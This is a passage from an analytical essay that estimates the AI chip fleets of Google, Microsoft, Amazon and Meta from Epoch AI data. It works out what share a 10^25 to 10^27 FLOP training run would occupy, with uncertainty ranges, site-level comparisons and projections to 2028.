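These figures are now almost a year old, but total sales can be used to update them roughly. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google's TPUs and about 4.5 million in total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, quarterly sales have been growing by about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, suppliers sold about 22 million more H100e in the first nine months of 2026, which brings the world total to just over 40 million. If chips start running three months after they are sold, roughly that many should be running at the end of December.

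If each company kept its share of the world total, its fleet slightly more than doubled between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026. Microsoft would then own about 7 million H100e, and Amazon and Meta about 5 million each. These extrapolations may be too high. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in sales had slowed, although the slowdown was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia also reported that hyperscalers' share of its revenue fell slightly around the start of the year.

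The evidence for Google is more direct. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That is double the previous quarter's figure and equal to 40% of all the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. The average chip in those shipments counted as 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a TPUv7. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun to ship the eighth generation, which presumably explains the difference.

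However, some of these TPUs never belong to Google. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom, and these don't count as Google's, unlike the TPUs Anthropic has long rented through Google's cloud. Broadcom was aiming to supply one gigawatt of them in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e. The deliveries are under way, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to several outside customers, and named Meta as another large TPU customer.

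Epoch AI expected Anthropic to get 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026, based on analysts' forecasts of more than four million for the year. Broadcom shipped only about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters combined, so Anthropic's share may be higher.

A rough estimate of Google's fleet therefore has to subtract these sales. Suppose that Broadcom shipped a million H100e of TPUs in the first quarter, as it did in the second, and that Anthropic took a million of the nine-month total. Google would then have gained about 3 million H100e in TPUs. If it also bought its usual share of Nvidia's sales, it would have added a little over a million H100e more, bringing its fleet to about 9 million at the end of September. The estimate could easily be off by a million or two.

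### Chips the count misses and chips a large run can't easily use

Microsoft and Meta also design their own AI chips, but Epoch AI does not count these because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. The omission was minor in 2025, though Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September 2026 that shipments of those chips were increasing.

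The count also covers only the chips a company owns, and all four companies can rent more. Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and other specialised cloud companies, partly to rent them to its own customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. CoreWeave had about 780,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, so if Microsoft's share of the chips matched its share of revenue, it was using about 350,000 H100e that don't appear in its total. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Epoch AI counts these as about 280,000 H100e.

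So a company could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP, or perhaps 10^27, entirely on chips that the ownership count assigns to someone else.

Other chips appear in the count but would be awkward to use for a large run. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, because the fleets grow much faster than they wear out. Including the very old ones hardly changes the count. Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 A100s worldwide in 2022 and 2023, but together they equal less than 300,000 H100e.

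Google's cheaper TPUs matter more. In the January 2026 run of the model, which covers sales to early November 2025, the v5e and v6e made up about 83% of the computing power in Google's TPUs. Google designed these chips to be inexpensive, and they have much less memory than the v5p and v7, which are intended for training. The v5p and v7 together came to only about 500,000 H100e. Developers can also train on the cheaper chips, so it would be wrong to exclude them, but utilisation would probably be lower on a very large model. The cheaper chips' share has also fallen a lot since then, because Broadcom now ships mostly the v7 and its successors.

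Location is another limit, at least for pre-training. In June 2025 the largest AI data centre in the world was Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. A ninety-day run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed slightly more than the whole site. This limit is easing, because the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months. But a large fleet is still spread over many sites, so a company that wants 325,000 chips in one place has far fewer options than you would expect from its total chip count.

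### The company, its laboratory and its tenants

Most of a large cloud company's AI chips are not available to its AI laboratory. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2025, and Google expected slightly more than half in 2026. Part of the cloud half still runs the Gemini models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, because businesses pay for them through the cloud division. The other half serves DeepMind's research, its consumer products, and systems that choose advertisements or rank videos.

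Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research take up about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. The average is 46%, or about 1.58 million H100e of Google's running chips. Epoch AI acknowledges significant guesswork in both percentages, and the resulting range is 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e. SemiAnalysis had estimated that training and research at DeepMind alone took 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's own figure, because adding the chips that serve Gemini to consumers would leave almost nothing for the rest of the company.

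Meta has no cloud division, but its recommendation systems, which decide what appears in people's Instagram feeds, are also large AI models. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but it later reorganised its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and spent heavily on hiring researchers. Epoch AI assumes that the lab had about half of Meta's running chips at the end of 2025, with a range from a third to four fifths, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

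| H100e at the end of 2025 (90% range) | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85) | 2.31 million (1.87–2.84) |
| Running | 3.42 million (2.62–4.55) | 1.72 million (1.31–2.29) |
| Available to the AI laboratory | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |

The laboratory figures include the chips that serve finished models to users, so even fewer are free for training. The figures also count all the chips a laboratory has access to, whether or not they are running, because Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many are idle at any moment.

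The right total to compare a training run with depends on who might notice the run. For a regulator who looks at Google as a whole, it is all the chips Google has running. Someone who allocates chips inside DeepMind would compare the run with a total less than half as large. The number of chips Google owns is useful mainly for checking purchases.

The main users of Microsoft's and Amazon's chips include tenants that train frontier models themselves. Microsoft's most important tenant is OpenAI, which also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. If all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 had been Microsoft's, they would have made up about 70% of Microsoft's running chips. The true share was lower, but OpenAI and its suppliers don't publish how much each supplier provides.

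Amazon's largest AI tenant is Anthropic, which had about 1.19 million H100e from all its suppliers at the end of 2025 (0.84 to 1.72 million). The New Carlisle site provided about 470,000 of these, and a second Amazon site in Mississippi probably provided up to 200,000 more. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips from the two sites, which is between a quarter and two fifths of what Amazon had running. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips from Amazon.

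Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories. Epoch AI presumes that these use much less compute than DeepMind or Meta's laboratory, but it has no estimate for Microsoft's or Amazon's. Outsiders therefore have a fair idea of how many chips each company has and some idea of how many its largest customers use, but very little idea of how many it keeps for its own models.

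## The share for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta

At the end of 2025, a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied a little under 1% of the AI chips Google had running and a little under 2% of Meta's. The shares for Microsoft and Amazon fall in between. The table gives the share for all three sizes of run, which take 3,250, 32,500 and 325,000 H100e at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

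| Run | Company | Share of chips owned, end 2025 | Share of chips running, end 2025 | Share of chips running, end 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Google | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| | Microsoft | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| | Amazon | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| | Meta | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.07% |
| 10^26 FLOP | Google | 0.65% | 0.95% | 0.36% |
| | Microsoft | 0.96% | 1.4% | 0.46% |
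| | Amazon | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.65% |
| | Meta | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.65% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Google | 6.5% | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| | Microsoft | 9.6% | 14% | 4.6% |
| | Amazon | 13% | 18% | 6.5% |
| | Meta | 14% | 19% | 6.5% |

The two "running" columns give each run's share of the company's installed chips. The "owned" column also counts chips the company has not yet installed, so it understates each run's share by a quarter to a third.

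The last column is a projection, because Epoch AI's ownership data stops at the end of 2025. It assumes that Google will have about 9 million H100e running at the end of 2026, Microsoft 7 million, and Amazon and Meta 5 million each. Those fleets would be 2.6 to 2.9 times as large as a year earlier. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If all four companies grew at that rate, the share for a run of 10^26 FLOP would be 0.52% at Microsoft, 0.69% at Amazon and 0.73% at Meta, slightly more than the table shows.

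The size of the run matters much more than the choice of company. The same run takes only about twice as large a share of Meta's chips as of Google's, whereas a run ten times larger takes ten times the share. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes one or two chips in every thousand at any of the four companies, and jobs of that size are not unusual. Meta, for example, trains the large models behind its recommendation systems on "thousands" of GPUs, according to Epoch AI. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes between a tenth and a fifth of the running chips, and few ordinary jobs can be that large.

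The conversion to H100e is rough, but Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, because a chip's arithmetic speed usually limits training more than its memory speed does. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning needs more chips, and the conversion is less accurate for it. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations, half of them in reinforcement learning, took about 81,000 H100e, or 2.4% of Google's running chips and 4.7% of Meta's.

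### How far one of these figures could be off

Google's 0.95% share for a run of 10^26 FLOP is a good figure to test, because Epoch AI publishes a range for the number of chips Google has running. The table varies that number, utilisation and duration one at a time, then sets all three to their extremes.

| What varies | Range | Share of Google's running chips | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
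| Running fleet | 4.55 to 2.62 million H100e | 0.71% to 1.2% | 1.7 |
| Utilisation | 50% to 30% | 0.76% to 1.3% | 1.7 |
| Duration | 180 to 30 days | 0.48% to 2.9% | 6 |
| All three | as above | 0.29% to 5.0% | 17 |

The last row exaggerates the uncertainty, since all three inputs would have to err in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel out. The share comes from multiplying and dividing the inputs, so their errors combine as ratios. For each input, take the natural logarithm of the last column and halve it, which gives 0.28 for the fleet, 0.26 for utilisation and 0.90 for duration. Then:

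combined factor = exp(√(0.28² + 0.26² + 0.90²)) ≈ 2.6

The middle of the combined range is about 1.2%. This is higher than 0.95% because the geometric mean of 30 and 180 days is 73 days, not 90. Dividing and multiplying 1.2% by 2.6 gives a range of roughly 0.45% to 3.1%.

Duration accounts for about 85% of the sum under the square root, the fleet for 8% and utilisation for 7%. The result depends on treating each range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value. For duration, this is only a convention, because there are no data on how long a company would let an undeclared run continue. Widening the utilisation range to 15–50%, to allow for poorly performing runs, changes the result to about 0.55–5%, and duration remains the largest source of uncertainty.

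Duration is probably better treated as a condition of the estimate than as an error. For a run of exactly ninety days, the uncertainty in the fleet and in utilisation (30–50%) gives a range of about 0.7% to 1.4% for Google. That is narrow enough for most purposes, because the judgment of whether a run would stand out should be much the same at either figure.

About two thirds of the uncertainty in the running fleet comes from the deployment lag, which is how long chips wait before they start running. The rest comes from the count of chips sold. Epoch AI drew the numbers of TPUs and Nvidia chips independently in its model of Google's fleet, but acknowledges that the two errors could be related. If both counts were always too high or too low together, the 90% range for the chips Google owns would widen from 4.25–5.85 million to about 4.0–6.1 million H100e, which would change the share only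 slightly. A better estimate of the deployment lag would help more than a better count of sales.

### A laboratory's share

A run that takes a tenth of Google's chips takes a much larger share of the chips Google DeepMind can use. The next table shows the same 325,000 H100e, for a run of 10^27 FLOP, as a share of successively smaller parts of the Google and Meta fleets at the end of 2025.

| Chips counted | Google | Meta |
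|---|---|---|
| Owned by the company | 6.5% | 14% |
| Running | 9.5% | 19% |
| Available to the AI laboratory | 21% (13–32%) | 33% (20–54%) |
| Used for the laboratory's research | about a third | perhaps two thirds |

The ranges in the third row reflect only Epoch AI's uncertainty about how many chips each laboratory has. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, every figure is a tenth as large, so even Meta Superintelligence Labs would need about 3% of its chips.

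The fourth row is much less certain, because neither company publishes how many of its laboratory's chips are left for research after serving users. For DeepMind, the evidence is an item called "Alphabet-level activities" in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. This item is mainly shared AI research, and it came to $16.76 billion in 2025. DeepMind probably pays less than a dollar per H100e-hour, because it mostly uses Google's own TPUs and no cloud company adds a margin. If half of the $16.76 billion went on compute, it would pay for more than a million H100e working all year. Epoch AI thinks this may be too high, but takes the accounts as weak evidence that DeepMind's research used on the order of a million H100e.

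There is no similar figure for Meta, so the "two thirds" assumes that its laboratory splits its compute as OpenAI does. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Meta may well devote more of its chips to research, since it has no comparable business selling access to its models, and the share would then be lower.

Microsoft's and Amazon's own laboratories are missing from the table because there is no public estimate of their compute, but their biggest AI tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, can serve as a comparison. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken 19% of the chips OpenAI was renting from all its suppliers at the end of 2025 and 27% of Anthropic's, which is similar to DeepMind's 21%. A hyperscaler's laboratory limited to its own allocation would therefore have to give up about as much other work as an independent developer would.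 Google's large fleet makes a run easier to absorb only if the run can also use chips from the rest of the company.

### The share of a year's chip-hours

The annual share doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, so it avoids the largest source of uncertainty in the fleet share. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses 702 million chip-hours. Google's 3.42 million running H100e would provide about 30 billion chip-hours in a year, so the run's annual share is 2.3%. The same calculation gives about 3.3% for Microsoft, 4.5% for Amazon and 4.7% for Meta. If all the chips Google owned are counted, not just those running, its share is 1.6%.

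These percentages assume that each fleet stays the same size all year, but none of the four does. Google had about 960,000 H100e running at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. If its fleet grew at a steady rate to 3.42 million, it averaged about 1.9 million during 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used 4.1% of that year's chip-hours. If the projection for December 2026 is right, the fleet will average about 5.8 million that year, and the share falls to 1.4%. The same calculation for Meta gives 7.7% in 2025 and 2.6% in 2026.

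Google's annual share for the same run could therefore be 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.3% or 4.1%, depending on the denominator. An auditor working from yearly totals would want the average fleet running that year, which is the hardest of these denominators to get from public sources.

The annual share is also the natural measure for a whole research programme, because experiments go on all year. If compute were split between research and final runs as it was at OpenAI in 2024, all the research behind final runs of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.3% of a year's chip-hours on Google's end-2025 fleet, and the final runs alone would take 0.23%.

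### One campus instead of the whole fleet

Pre-training generally needs its chips close together, so a run that uses a small share of a company's chips can still use a very large share of those at its site. The four companies' largest campuses compared as follows in late May 2026, according to Epoch AI's data on individual sites.

| Company and campus | H100e | Site share, 10^26 FLOP | Site share, 10^27 FLOP | Days for 10^27 FLOP on the whole site |
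|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 | 4.3% | 43% | 38 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 | 4.7% | 47% | 42 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | 7.2% | 72% | 65 |
| Google, Pryor (North) | 310,000 | 10% | more than the whole site | 94 |

The site shares are again for ninety-day runs. They rank the companies in almost the reverse order of the fleet shares. Google has by far the most chips, but spreads them over many sites of moderate size. Meta has the smallest fleet of the four, but had the largest single campus in the world at that time. In late May, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken perhaps 12% of the chips Meta had running, assuming steady growth through the year, and 43% of those at Prometheus.

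The Google figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's site data cover only a minority of the world's AI compute, so Google may have a larger campus that isn't in them. Some of its known sites are also close together, such as the three around Columbus, Ohio, which had about 520,000 H100e in total in May. If the links between those three were fast enough for one training job, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take a little under two thirds of their combined capacity.

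A company could also use a whole campus to finish quickly. On 700,000 H100e, roughly the capacity of New Carlisle in the spring, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about four days and a run of 10^27 FLOP about six weeks. These times assume the job still reaches 40% utilisation, which gets harder as more chips have to stay synchronised. A four-day run would end before many weekly or monthly reports came out, but all other work on the campus would have to stop during it.

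By November 2026, the largest AI data centre was a SpaceX site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e in September, roughly 1.1 million of them at the larger site, Colossus 2. Colossus 2's chips could together finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 27 days, although SpaceX rents some of them to other companies.

A site's capacity can also be compared with the size of GPT-4's training run instead of a threshold. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta campus, then the largest in the world with about 370,000 H100e, could complete 23 runs of that size a month. Lee used 16-bit speeds to match the way OpenAI trained GPT-4. The same calculation at 40% utilisation gives a similar figure, about 20 runs a month.

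Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4 with a later Meta model implies that training GPT-4 took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. At Lee's rate, one campus could therefore complete more than forty runs a month at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or four at California's threshold of 10^26. Lee's figure is the hardware's capacity, and nobody suggests that Microsoft or OpenAI used the site this way.

### Two past runs

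Meta's Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the method because Meta published both the size of the training run and the hardware. According to Meta's July 2024 paper, training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to about 16,000 H100s. The formula gives 12,350 H100s for 90 days, or 16,000 for about 70 days, and both are plausible given that maximum.

Meta's total number of chips is less certain than the number the run used. According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year and have the equivalent of 600,000 by year-end. The run's 16,000 chips are 2.7% of 600,000, and 2.8% of the 562,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Meta had running at the end of 2024. But the run was over by July, when many of those chips had yet to arrive. Subtracting the planned purchases from 600,000 leaves about 260,000 for the start of the year, and 16,000 is 6% of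 that. The share during the run was probably between 3% and 6%.

A leading training run took only a few per cent of Meta's chips as early as 2024, but a considerably larger share of the chips that Meta used for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about 248,000 H100e for frontier AI at the end of 2024, with a range of 124,000 to 480,000. The run would have needed 6.5% of the central estimate. It would also have used two thirds of the chips in either of the 24,000-chip clusters that Meta had announced.

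The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, almost exactly the standard case of 32,500 chips. That was about 5.7% of the chips Meta had running at the end of 2024, and 1.9% of those it had running a year later. By late 2024 Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, so Behemoth needed less than a third of the capacity Meta had set aside for such work. Outsiders know about the run because Meta chose to disclose it. Meta never released the model, so they had no product from which to infer the run.

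GPT-4 is a weaker check, because OpenAI has not published the size of the run and Microsoft has not published the size of its fleet in 2022, when the training took place. Lee gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. A run of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP over that period would need about 18,500 of Nvidia's A100s, the main training chip at the time, at 40% utilisation, or nearly 25,000 at 30%.

If Microsoft's 21% share of Nvidia's sales in 2024 also held for the nearly 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, it acquired about 190,000, and GPT-4 would have needed 10% to 13% of that number. That percentage may be too low because many of the 190,000 arrived after the training had finished, or too high because the count leaves out any A100s that Microsoft bought before 2022. Epoch AI also has significant uncertainty about most hyperscalers' shares of Nvidia's sales before 2024, so the true figure could be quite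 different. A reasonable guess is that GPT-4's training run took a tenth to a fifth of Microsoft's AI chips.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was renting about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. The chips used to train GPT-4 were equivalent to about 5,900 H100e, about 6% of that total, though OpenAI was presumably renting far fewer when it trained the model. To repeat the run in ninety days on H100-class chips, Microsoft would need about 6,200 of them, about 0.25% of what it had running at the end of 2025.

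## How the share changes as fleets grow

GPT-4's training run would take a far smaller share of Microsoft's chips now than it did in 2022, because the fleet has grown and the run has not. For any run and any fleet, the change over a year is:

next year's share = this year's share × growth of the run ÷ growth of the fleet

Both growth figures are factors, so a fleet that doubles has a growth of 2. The run's growth is measured in the H100e it occupies, which are proportional to its FLOP if duration and utilisation stay the same. If a fleet grows 2.5-fold and the run stays the same size, the share falls to 40% of what it was. If the run grows fivefold while the fleet grows 2.5-fold, the share doubles.

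The answer therefore depends on what "a frontier run" means in 2028. On recent trends, the share falls steadily for a run with the same number of operations as today's, and much faster for a run that produces a model as capable as today's. It rises for the largest run anyone attempts by then.

### How fast the fleets are growing

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January, Epoch AI had published a faster rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. That rate also describes quarterly sales, although the January headline referred to total computing capacity. The two rates differ mainly because the January fit includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4,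 while the October fit starts after that surge. The 2.5-fold rate is therefore the better guide to the next few years.

The stock of chips grows at a slightly different rate from sales. It tripled in 2025 because that year's sales were very large compared with all earlier sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, suppliers will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026, on top of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, so the stock will grow 2.65-fold. In later years, its annual growth would approach 2.5-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading individual machines had been growing at a similar pace, doubling every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year.

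The five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their fleets grew about 7% a year faster than the world total. Their share of Nvidia's sales has slipped a little recently, so the projections below use an annual growth factor of 2.5 for every company.

### A run of fixed size

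Testing the rule against the past requires fleet estimates from a single data series. Epoch AI's January table lists the computing power each supplier sold in every quarter. By the end of June 2024, the total was about 3.6 million H100e, including 2.4 million in Nvidia chips for customers outside China and 470,000 in Google's TPUs. Multiplying the Nvidia figure by each company's share of Nvidia's sales, then adding AMD and in-house chips, gives a rough estimate of each fleet.

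| Company | Owned, mid-2024 (H100e) | Share for 10^26 FLOP, mid-2024 | Same, end 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.67 million | 4.9% | 0.65% |
| Microsoft | 0.57 million | 5.7% | 0.96% |
| Amazon | 0.39 million | 8.3% | 1.3% |
| Meta | 0.35 million | 9.2% | 1.4% |

The Amazon figure uses the table's Trainium2 count, reduced in line with Epoch AI's later correction. The same method puts Google at 1.30 million H100e at the end of 2024, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 1.36 million, so the other estimates are probably close too.

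Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, the share fell by a factor of 6 to 7.5, or 3.3- to 3.8-fold a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have been a major job at any of the four companies at the start of that period and a small one at the end.

Mixing data series would understate this growth. Voronoi charted an older set of Epoch AI estimates that put Google's fleet at 1.24 million H100e in mid-2024, nearly twice the figure above. Comparing that older estimate with the end-2025 count would suggest that the fleet had quadrupled, when it had grown more than sevenfold.

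The next table projects the share for a run of 10^27 FLOP on the chips Google owns, at several rates of fleet growth.

| Growth of Google's fleet | End 2025 | End 2026 | End 2027 | End 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 6.5% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 3.3-fold a year | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2.5-fold in 2026, then constant spending | 6.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

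The figures are about one and a half times as high when calculated as a share of the chips Google has running, so the 2.5-fold row would start at 9.5% and end at 0.6%.

If a fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, the share taken by a run of a given size falls tenfold in two and a half years. By the middle of 2028, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about the same share of Google's chips as a run of 10^26 FLOP did at the end of 2025. Legal thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, so a run at the threshold gets harder to see every year unless legislators raise the number.

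These projections depend on the date of the starting figure. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article that put the world's stock at 20 million AI chips "today" and projected about 200 million by the end of 2028. But 20 million is Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, in H100e, and four doublings from that date give 320 million by the end of 2028. Google owned roughly a quarter of the total at the end of 2025. If it kept that proportion, the run would take 0.65% of Google's chips in 2028 on the newspaper's figure and 0.4% on the corrected one.

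The share of a single site that a run takes is falling even faster, because the computing power of the largest data centre doubles every seven months. A ninety-day run of 10^27 FLOP, too big for the largest site in June 2025, would have needed about 30% of Colossus 2 in September 2026. So each year, the need to keep chips close together does less to make a run visible.

### What could slow the fleets

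Fleet growth depends on how much companies spend and how much computing power a dollar buys. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. Together, these rates imply that new capacity grows about 2.2-fold a year, a little below the measured 2.5-fold.

Spending growth is the part most likely to slow, since hyperscalers' capital expenditure was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The last row of the table shows the run's share if spending stays flat after 2026. Google's fleet still grows, because a constant budget keeps adding chips and the chips keep improving. The run's share falls by almost half in 2027 and by more than a third in 2028. The decline would stop only if companies stopped adding to their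 fleets.

Supply may also limit growth. According to Epoch AI, the two main bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data, and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Chip Briefing cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the industry's memory capacity will grow by only a quarter in the two years to mid-2029. Manufacturers can divert memory from phones and computers to AI chips and switch production lines to the high-bandwidth kind, but neither can support 2.5-fold growth for long if total capacity grows that slowly.

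Electricity is a third constraint. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing power. If Google's fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 78 million H100e at the end of 2028. Even if efficiency kept improving at recent rates, those chips would need roughly 30 to 40 gigawatts, or sixteen to twenty times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. One company might reach that capacity in three years, but it would be a very large construction project, so I think the 0.4% figure for 2028 is nearer the low end of what is likely.

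### The largest run of the day

The largest training runs have grown faster than fleets. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). In a fleet growing 2.5-fold a year, the share taken by the largest run therefore doubles every year. The largest known run, Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If both growth rates hold from there, a ninety-day frontier run would take 3.3% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, 6.5% a year later, 13% at the end of 2027 and 26% at the end of 2028. At Meta it would take more than half of the fleet by then, which would be too much for anyone to overlook.

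Past frontier models have fit the trend well. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and applied fourfold annual growth. This predicted 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at about 2 × 10^25, and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out at about 5 × 10^25. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, released in July 2025, training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year on average. At that rate, the share would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of doubling.

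But the same analysis found that growth in the ten largest models of the day had slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. One possible reason, in which Epoch AI was not confident, is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

Something similar may be happening now, for financial reasons. If the fivefold trend continues, a run at the end of 2028 would need about 44 billion chip-hours. That would cost $129 billion at November 2026 prices, or about $77 billion if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year until then. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026.

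Recent runs also look smaller than the trend implies. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the record at almost 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. No known run comes close, and Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next flagship, which is not yet in training, is less than a third of that. A larger undisclosed run is possible, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer can lead without following the trend. If leading developers keep their largest runs near 10^26 FLOP, such a run's share of a hyperscaler's fleet falls by 60% a year, as it does for any run of fixed size.

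### How long a run can last

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs, which do not need more chips at any one time. If compute grew fivefold a year and run length about 1.5-fold, the computing power in use at any moment grew about 3.3-fold a year. On a fleet growing 2.5-fold a year, a run's share would then have risen by about a third a year. It would have doubled each year if run length had stayed the same.

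This can't continue for long. GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days in 2022, so growth of 1.5-fold a year would have brought the largest runs to more than a year by 2026. A very long run wastes effort because it begins with methods that are out of date by the time it ends. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and a deadline, and methods improve by a factor of r each year. A run that starts L years before the deadline, with the methods of its starting date, achieves an amount of useful training proportional to:

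L ÷ r^L

For a developer with a fixed supply of chips, the best length for a training run is L = 1 ÷ ln r, where L is in years and r is the factor by which methods improve each year. That is about eleven months if methods improve threefold a year, and under seven if they improve sixfold. A developer whose chip supply is also growing does better to wait for some of the new chips, which shortens the best run to between four and six months.

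The limit on training duration is soft, because developers can change their methods partway through a run, especially in its later stages. It affects open and hidden runs differently. Once runs stop getting longer, developers must either double the share of the fleet they use each year or let growth in training compute fall below fivefold a year.

A company trying to hide a training run could stretch it from ninety days to a year, which would cut its share of the fleet to a quarter of what it was. Eighteen months of fleet growth would cut the share by about as much anyway. Stretching the run further sacrifices much of what it could achieve. With methods improving threefold a year, a two-year run achieves about two thirds as much as an eleven-month run that starts thirteen months later on the same chips.

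### A run of fixed capability

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Earlier estimates put this reduction at a factor of around three a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six. Since the fleet also grows 2.5-fold a year, the share of it needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 7.5 to 15 a year.

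The table starts with a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train at the end of 2025 and shows what an equally capable one would take later.

| | End 2025 | End 2026 | End 2027 | End 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold gain: FLOP | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| H100e for 90 days | 325,000 | 108,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of chips Google owns | 6.5% | 0.87% | 0.12% | 0.015% |
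| Sixfold gain: FLOP | 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| H100e for 90 days | 325,000 | 54,000 | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of chips Google owns | 6.5% | 0.44% | 0.03% | 0.002% |

With a sixfold gain, the run drops below California's threshold in spring 2027 and below the EU's during 2028. By then, 1,500 H100e would be enough for the run, and many companies besides hyperscalers have that many.

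These projections are only as good as the efficiency estimate, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They found k by comparing models of different sizes within a family that shared a training recipe. They then used k to calculate b for every model and measured how fast b rose among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, so efficiency grew each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

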